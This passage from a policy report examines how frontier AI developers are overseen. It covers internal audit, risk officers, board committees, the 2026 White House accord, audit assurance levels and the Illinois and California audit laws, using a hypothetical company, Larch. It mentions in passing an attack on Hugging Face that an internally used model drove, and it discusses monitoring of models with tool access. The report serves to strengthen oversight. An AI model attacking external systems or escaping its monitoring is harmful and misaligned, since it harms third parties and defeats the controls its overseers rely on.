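| System | Whether access limits, logs and alerts work in daily use | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the risk officer's objections reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they require scarce specialists and may need repeating whenever the model changes. They also can't protect the weights from theft. Audits of systems and governance cover more of the company and stay useful for longer. For a developer with a small audit budget, system audits are probably the best place to start. Larch already has people testing Alder, and both the Hugging Face attack and the filter gap at Anthropic involved failures in the controls around models.

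Frontier developers make a major release about every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, so about three would come out between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing some subjects more often than others. Larch might audit its governance once a year and its access controls every quarter, add a quick review after an incident, and use software to check the logs continuously.

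The company also has to choose between employing auditors and hiring an outside firm. Employees can have wider access to secrets and learn how the company really works, but they depend on the company for their jobs. An outside firm may be more independent, but every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of the two, with a chief audit executive who works inside the company and brings in specialists when needed.

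Auditors need access to sensitive material to do their job well. They can learn from policies and organisation charts what is supposed to happen, but they learn more about what did happen from interviews, incident records and test results, and can check it directly in logs, code and monitoring systems. However, an auditor who can read all of Larch's code and logs is one more insider who could steal them. Larch could limit access by seniority, provide a secure room from which nothing can be copied, or set a time limit on each permission.

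These design arguments draw on experience in other industries. Gomez and colleagues haven't tried the arrangements at an AI developer, so the ratings in the table are informed judgements.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have used risk officers and internal auditors for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have been able to compare banks with one another. But in 2022 Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. The evidence is better for some of its parts, especially the risk officer.

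Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored each one on the strength and independence of its risk management, using factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses).

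The result fits the idea that a powerful risk officer prevents losses. Banks strengthening their controls after a loss wouldn't explain it, because the researchers used each bank's earlier score to predict its later risk. But general caution might explain it, if cautious banks tended both to hire strong risk officers and to avoid dangerous loans.

The reporting line seems to matter too. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This is some support for letting Larch's risk officer go to the board without the chief executive's permission. However, the evidence comes from one crisis and measures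 only benefits to shareholders, and a control can protect shareholders while leaving the public exposed, or protect the public at shareholders' expense.

Credit Suisse had risk officers, risk committees and internal audit, and still lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board, and its report, published that July, found no fraud. Staff in the trading business and the risk department had known for months that Archegos was exceeding the bank's limits, but neither group made Archegos reduce its positions in time. The risk department had the information it needed but didn't use its authority or raise the problem at a high enough level.

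Critics had already described most of these weaknesses. In a 2015 paper that Schuett summarises, Arndorfer and Minto argue that banks reward traders for profit more than for caution, that risk staff are not independent enough of those traders and often lack the skill to challenge them, and that the quality of an audit depends on the auditors. Others warn that when several people are responsible for a risk, each may assume that someone else is managing it.

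The failure at Credit Suisse probably applies to AI companies more readily than the statistics do. An AI company can also know about a breach and let the work continue, if the team is busy, the project is valued and the risk department doesn't insist on stopping. OpenAI's responders also had a warning in June and didn't stop the evaluation. The remedy at Larch would be to have work stop automatically when certain limits are breached, and to require a named executive to restart it.

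The statistical results depend on conditions that AI developers don't share. Banks lose money on loans every year, so researchers can compare dozens of them and see which controls were associated with smaller losses. There are only a few frontier developers, and the catastrophes they are trying to prevent haven't happened. Bank risk officers also have decades of data on defaults, while Lind has to judge a model that may be different next month. The studies are a reason for Larch to give Lind a senior position and let her speak to the board directly, but they can't be used to estimate how much safer that would make Alder.

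## Board oversight

Lind's objection to the Alder plan could go no further than the chief executive unless Larch has arranged for its directors to hear it. A board appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them, so it is the last body inside the company that can stop a dangerous project.

### What directors need before they can act

Directors need some reports that don't pass through the chief executive. Under the arrangement suggested for Larch, the chief executive can lift Lind's hold by sending the board written reasons. Directors would then read only the chief executive's side, so Lind should also send them her objection. She and the head of audit should also meet a board committee several times a year without other managers present.

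Some reports can't wait for a board meeting. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks, two weeks and six days before the attack on Hugging Face. If a board meets every 13 weeks and a warning is equally likely to come at any point in that cycle, the chance of a meeting between the warning and the attack is about 46 per cent for the first warning, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. Larch therefore needs a rule on which events staff must report to the committee's chair within a day.

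Most boards are short of expertise and time. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, which would take a director more than six hours to read at 30 pages an hour. At least one director should be able to tell whether a test of Alder's hacking skills was too easy. The committee should also have money to hire its own advisers.

Almost any board can dismiss its chief executive, but few would do so over one disputed test. A power to delay a particular project for a month is easier to use. This power should cover training and internal use as well as releases, because the main driver of the July attack was a model that OpenAI used only internally.

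### Directors' legal duty in Delaware

American corporate law gives directors some reason to set up risk reporting. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges have developed directors' duty of oversight in a series of shareholder lawsuits.

The duty of oversight takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. This cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement that brought the company no money. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them.

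Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a test in 2006 for when directors breach their duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2015, listeria in products from Blue Bell Creameries, which made little besides ice cream, killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussions of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results to it. Managers had received several warnings, but the board minutes contained no evidence that directors had heard about them. The directors argued that the company was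 subject to food regulation and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court did not accept that this amounted to board-level monitoring of a risk that was "mission critical" for the company.

The Boeing ruling of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the full board didn't discuss it regularly, and that staff had no way to get safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, according to the complaint, directors treated it largely as a publicity problem and left the aircraft flying. The judge allowed the claim against them to proceed.

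The courts let both cases continue on the assumption that the allegations were true, but neither court found the directors liable. Blue Bell's case later settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must first show, with specific facts, that the board couldn't fairly decide whether to sue. They get most of those facts by inspecting company records, and in 2025 Delaware largely limited these inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

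In a case closer to AI, however, a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder claim against the directors of SolarWinds in 2022. Hackers had used the company's software to break into its customers' systems, and the shareholders complained that the board had hardly discussed cybersecurity. The judge found that the reporting was poor, but that the facts didn't suggest bad faith and the directors hadn't knowingly let the company break the law.

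Safety is plausibly "mission critical" for a company that warns its own products could cause a catastrophe. A frontier developer's directors may also be more exposed to liability than SolarWinds' were, because California now makes it unlawful for a large developer to depart from its own published framework. A director who learned of such a violation from a quarterly briefing and did nothing would have a much weaker defence. In 2023 another Delaware judge held that senior managers also owe a duty of oversight, so someone in Lind's position might break the law by keeping a serious warning from the board.

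The board's duty of oversight primarily protects the company. Any damages go to the company for its own losses, and people harmed by a model can't use this kind of claim to recover theirs. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta listed Delaware as their state of incorporation in annual reports filed in early 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Directors of Texas companies also have duties, but since 2025 a listed Texas company has been able to require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of its shares before they sue on its behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would be up to $30 billion of shares.

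### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, and appoints and can remove its directors. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety practices at OpenAI and the affiliates it controls.

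In October 2025, two state attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted certain conditions. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee also has a contractual "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

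These are strong powers, but it is unclear whether they cover training and internal use. The committee's remit includes model development, so its approval right may extend to both, but a release is the only thing the agreement mentions halting.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since the company announced it with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member (OpenAI, 2024). Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit business. He can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors.

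Most of the other OpenAI Foundation directors also sat on the business's board at the time of the restructuring, so they were supervising a company they helped to direct. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors had to be off the business's board within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and the committee. He attends the business's board meetings without a vote, which appears to satisfy Delaware's condition about seven weeks before the deadline. California's agreement refers to "one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) besides Kolter, and it is unclear whether a new appointee counts.

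There is little public evidence that the committee has used its power to stop anything. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff present material changes to the framework "for oversight" to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved in that decision.

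The attorneys general are probably the strongest outside check on any of these boards, because they can act without owning shares or proving that the company lost money. At OpenAI, senior staff of the business must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, the Foundation must give notice before any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by opponents of the restructuring, calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still considers it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

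### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect members of its board but can't halt a release by itself. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees hold a special class of share that let them elect one of five directors at first, and eventually three. They have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

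Anthropic changed the arrangement as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Under its October 2026 filing, as described in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust still elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders get 50.1 per cent of the votes on the remaining directors and on most other shareholder matters. In a more detailed but second-hand account, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh who could break a tie. The seventh needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If this account is right, the trust's majority depends partly on the founders' agreement.

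The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a project over his objection, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and those directors would have to outvote the rest of the board. That might work in a dispute lasting months, but it would probably take too long if the trust had six days' warning.

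A board committee on safety and risk could act faster. Its two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is useful experience in deciding whether something is safe enough to release. Neither man is an AI researcher, while OpenAI's committee includes two. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar criticism of the trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that it looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

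The trust has used its power to choose directors, but there is no public record of the trust or the board stopping a model.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes in their companies, and neither company has an outside trust. Google DeepMind's safety councils are part of management. In 2025 Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit about competition law by agreeing to create a separate board committee on risk and compliance, but the committee's work covers much more than AI.

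Meta's board has a privacy committee because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, required one in 2019. Mark Zuckerberg can't remove its members by himself. It is one of the few independent board committees that a government has ordered a technology company to create, though it deals with personal data.

The share sale at SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Musk has fewer colleagues who could outvote him than each Anthropic founder would, because Anthropic's plan spreads founder control across seven people.

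| Company | Board-level body | Who controls the seats | Public record of use on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The Foundation's board appoints the business's directors | Reviewed o1's safety assessment |
| Anthropic | Two-member safety and risk committee, with a trust outside the board | The trust elects a majority; founders dominate votes for the rest | The trust has elected directors |
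| Google | Risk and compliance committee of Alphabet's board | Alphabet's founders hold most votes | No known stoppage |
| Meta | Committees on risk and on privacy | Zuckerberg holds most votes | No known stoppage |
| xAI | Independent committee promised under the White House accord | Musk controls SpaceX | No known stoppage |

### The White House accord

All five of these developers have promised to give an independent board committee a role in AI safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes the document as two pages long, including a page of signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

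1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
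4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and ensures that the company fixes what the others find.

The oversight structure in the White House AI accord resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee will "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors. Read literally, this gives directors several sources of information besides the chief executive. Because the controls apply during training, the accord also covers models that the company never releases. But the signatories didn't promise the committee any power to delay or stop work.

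The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

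On 4 October, Trump announced a task force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Members met the companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord.

 CNA (2026) reported these deadlines from the White House's statement:

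| Deadline | What the companies would do | The White House's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | They "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | They "will aim" to |

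The board's part has the weakest wording and one of the latest dates, four months after the signing. The timing is also awkward, because auditors could start work a month before companies have minimum standards to audit against. A committee that meets in January may have little to review except plans, so its later meetings will be more informative.

The accord named xAI as a participant, but the White House listed SpaceX in December. If the committee is part of SpaceX's board, its members could in principle ask about the data centres and the rest of the group as well as Grok.

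### Enforcing a voluntary promise

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". On the day of the signing, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement. It sets no penalty, and a member of the public would struggle to sue over it as a contract.

Consumer-protection law is a more promising route. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers about something important to their choices, and it has brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. Suppose Larch signed a similar pledge and announced that it had hired an external auditor when it hadn't. The FTC could probably act on that false statement if it mattered to customers. If Larch instead hired a friendly consultant for two days, its lawyers could argue about what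 "independent" means. If Larch only said that it would "aim" to hold a committee meeting, the FTC would find it very hard to show that missing the date was deceptive.

The FTC may also be reluctant. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is the official best placed to bring a case, but he also helps to lead the task force and so has a role in a policy that relies on companies to police themselves. Other officials could act without him. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pursue listed companies that mislead investors, and state attorneys general can enforce their own consumer laws. Crowell & Moring describes all of these authorities as increasingly aggressive towards AI companies.

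A developer could make its promise more binding by writing the four layers into its published safety framework, which California's attorney general can enforce. The accord's signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A law could also give the board committee the power to stop work, which the accord does not.

### Dependence on managers and investors

Critics of board oversight argue that directors know mostly what managers tell them and keep their seats only while investors are content. Both problems appeared at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest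 backer. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A law firm's review later found that concerns about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal, so the episode isn't a direct test of how a board handles a dangerous model. It still shows the limits of formal independence. Investors couldn't vote those directors out, but the company needed the investors' money and its own staff.

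A board's reliance on managers for information is the easier problem to fix, because directors can hear directly from risk officers, auditors and worried employees. Managers still decide what to measure, so a board committee should sometimes commission its own tests.

Investors' influence is harder to limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted investors' power to choose directors, but Anthropic has given much of that power to its founders, who also have a large stake in the company's success. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Head Topics, thinks Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can hold the company accountable on safety only up to a point. Giving directors powers that don't threaten the whole company would partly address the problem. Staff and investors are much less likely to revolt over a two-week delay to one model than over the dismissal of a founder, particularly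 if the company agreed in advance which test results would cause a delay.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a committee that rarely objects is weak or has managers who anticipate its objections. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Larch's committee could help outsiders do this by publishing each year how many decisions it reviewed, how many it delayed or changed, and how many days a first warning from staff took to reach it.

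## Outside auditors and continuous supervision

Larch's committee could publish all of those figures, but readers would have to trust that they were accurate. An outside auditor can choose which records to examine, compare the company's statements with them, and repeat tests to check the results. METR did some of this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Readers usually can't spot a mistake like that from a survey's totals alone.

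Auditors are better at checking facts than judgements. They can find out whether Larch logged every session with its unreleased model, Alder, in April. They can't confirm in the same way that the risk of sabotage is "very low", although they can show if the evidence for that judgement is weak.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading about the rest. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers the social effects.

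Auditors would need information that companies rarely show to outsiders. Governance records, such as release checklists and logs of escalated problems, show who approved a decision and what they knew. Staff interviews show whether people follow the written procedure. For example, a company's policy might give its risk officer the full results of every security drill, but the officer might tell auditors that she usually gets a one-page summary.

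Records of computing power can reveal work that nobody mentioned. Suppose Larch's machines could have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations in a quarter at their normal rate of use, but its project records account for only 1.7 × 10^26. The missing 3 × 10^25 would have been enough for all the fine-tuning in the earlier example of Larch and Rowan. The machines may have been idle, or someone may have trained a version of a model that isn't in the inventory. The auditors could ask for the scheduling logs to find out.

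Outside auditors could leak secrets, just as internal ones could. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from company mergers, where "clean teams" see confidential material but stay out of any decision in which knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also use laptops that the company monitors, or each auditor could see only one part of the company's operations. Software may eventually help too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, which runs evaluations while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

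An audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that Larch monitors everything Alder does might assume that Alder has 12 tools. If an engineer adds a thirteenth, the finding lapses until someone checks the new tool. They also propose checking the fastest-changing parts of a company most often, much as Gomez and colleagues do for internal audit. Anthropic's February report similarly listed circumstances that would reopen its argument, but Anthropic itself judges whether one of them has occurred.

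### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in how much they prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Access | Scope | What auditors take on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
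|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests of several versions of a model from the outside, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart and a few internal documents | One system, usually over a few weeks | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable; pilots had taken place | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods | $1 million or more |
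| 3. High | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any system or decision | All the company's activities, over several years | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has tampered with the hardware supply chain | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; inspections at short notice | Everything relevant to risk, continuously | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

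Level 1 was the peak of existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, perhaps any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Their dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments starting soon, and they call the costs very uncertain.

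Auditors can catch mistakes at levels 1 and 2, and at level 2 they can also catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. They are much less likely to catch deliberate fraud. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues modelled it partly on arms control verification, and suggest that governments might one day need it to check an agreement between the United States and China.

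Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models or test products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit from more auditing. But the levels would also limit what these organisations could claim. Auditors who had spent three weeks testing one model, for example, would have to state that they knew little about the rest of the company.

### One claim at each level

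Suppose Larch claims that "every internal model with tool access is monitored". The auditors and Larch must first agree on what this means. They define a tool as anything that lets a model run commands or reach the internet, and they count a model as monitored if software records its actions and checks them within ten minutes. The claim covers the versions that Quill, the outside contractor, is testing.

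At level 1, the auditors spend three weeks testing Alder and read Larch's description of its monitoring. Larch also gives them a list of 40 model versions with tool access and a signed statement that it monitors them all. The auditors can report that Larch's documents describe monitoring for Alder and that they found nothing to contradict this, but for the other 39 versions they can rely only on Larch's statement.

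At level 2, the auditors have several months and can look at more systems. They pick 15 of the 40 versions at random and make each one perform a harmless action that the monitor should flag. If two of the 40 have no monitor, the auditors have about a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one, or about 87 per cent if they test 25 versions. They also interview the engineers who connect new tools, who may admit to skipping the registration form when they are in a hurry.

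The level-2 sample still comes from Larch's own list. If a team is running a version that nobody registered, the auditors could test all 40 versions on the list and not find it. An interview or a gap in the computing records might lead them to it, but they would need some luck.

At level 3, the auditors can continuously view Larch's computing records, so they can start from each running job and check that it matches a registered model and a working monitor. The forty-first version would appear as a job without a match. The auditors still have to assume that the records are accurate, and a group of senior engineers who controlled the recording system might be able to deceive them.

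At level 4, several independent teams check the chips, use logs that reveal tampering, and make unannounced visits. Larch could also be required to allow rewards for staff who report unaccounted-for computing work. The auditors could then confirm the claim even if they suspected that Larch's managers were trying to hide a model.

Even a level-4 audit of this claim would not cover what happens after an alert. OpenAI's monitor worked on 27 June, but staff let the evaluation continue. Larch should therefore also claim that a named person stops the work after certain alerts, and have the auditors check this second claim.

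### Embedded evaluators

A yearly audit can easily miss a critical period. If auditors visit for three weeks a year, starting on a random date, their visit has about a 17 per cent chance of overlapping with a six-week period like the one between OpenAI's first warning and the Hugging Face attack.

One alternative is to keep outside evaluators in the company all year. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI later made an agreement with four outside organisations. Whether this amounts to embedding depends on how often the outsiders are at the company and what they can see without asking.

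Evaluators who saw alerts as they arrived could have asked on 27 June why the evaluation was still running, whereas those who received a selection of documents each month would probably have heard about the alert after the attack. The contract also has to specify whom the evaluators can tell. If they can speak only to the research managers they are evaluating, they add little to what Lind already does. They should be able to go to the board, and to a government if the board doesn't respond.

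Embedded evaluators need the company's permission to be there unless the law gives them a right to stay. A company that dislikes their findings could decline to renew their contract or gradually stop inviting them to meetings. It could make this harder for itself by agreeing in advance to publish the reason whenever an evaluator leaves.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

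Most of the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The auditor's report must include:

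- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviations
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has given power to the senior staff responsible for them
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The Illinois audit comes closest to a company-wide audit in its assessment of internal controls. At Larch, the auditor would have to consider whether Lind can actually delay a project. But the act's rules on reporting critical safety incidents and protecting staff are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether Larch reported incidents within the 72-hour deadline.

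The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act doesn't mention interviews or tests of live models. A developer could argue that documents are enough, and an auditor could reply that assessing a control in detail requires seeing it work. The audit could be closer to level 1 or level 2, depending on whose argument prevails.

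A developer can also pass an audit by promising little. If Larch wrote its monitoring claim into its framework, the auditor would have to check it, at least for models above the compute threshold. But if Larch wrote only that it "may consider" monitoring internal models, the auditor could find full compliance even if Larch did no monitoring. Such auditing can easily become box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by letting auditors choose their own tests and compare a company with best practice elsewhere. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

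The Illinois legislature tried to keep auditors independent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. If the developer replaces it after a harsh first report, the auditor loses $4 million in future fees, even though the contract doesn't tie its pay to its findings.

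At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Illinois could move toward this without much new administration because it already charges large developers for the cost of running the act. The legislature could raise those fees and have the state choose and pay the auditors.

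The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they could learn less about a weakness than the developer's own directors. The public part should still help with enforcement, because the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework, and an auditor's account of a deviation would be good evidence.

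A company that skips an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first fine is about the price of a level-2 audit, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade a company determined to keep outsiders away, though the publicity might.

### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require frontier developers to have audits. In September 2026 it passed two laws about the people who carry them out.

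AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must be registered, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. They also can't assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

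AB 1405 also requires auditors to state the limits of their work, including any part of the agreed scope they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. If Larch let its auditors see the logs for Alder but not for its other models, they would have to disclose that in their report, though the law doesn't require them to give the report to anyone but Larch.

Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, because applicants describe their services, standards and certifications but the law doesn't require an examination. SB 813 deals with expertise more directly by requiring the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency will consider auditors' technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies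 they assess, and must create procedures for suspending or removing designated organizations.

Using one of these organisations is voluntary. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A good audit therefore helps a careful developer somewhat, but a court can still decide that the audit missed the problem.

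The Illinois and California rules may conflict. Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or keeping material, while California requires registered auditors to keep for ten years the documents that support their results. A firm auditing Larch for both states could perhaps leave the evidence in a locked archive on Larch's premises, under a contract that bars Larch from changing the evidence. A firm auditing Larch only for Illinois may not need to register in California, since "state law" in a California statute presumably means California law.

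The shortage of qualified people, which also affects internal audit, is harder to solve by law. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. California treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards, but few accountants could assess Alder without help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists from several organisations, which seems the most practical arrangement while specialists are scarce.

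The first compulsory audits in California and Illinois don't start until 2028, so 2027 will mostly be a year of preparation there, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

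### Continuous supervision on the model of banks

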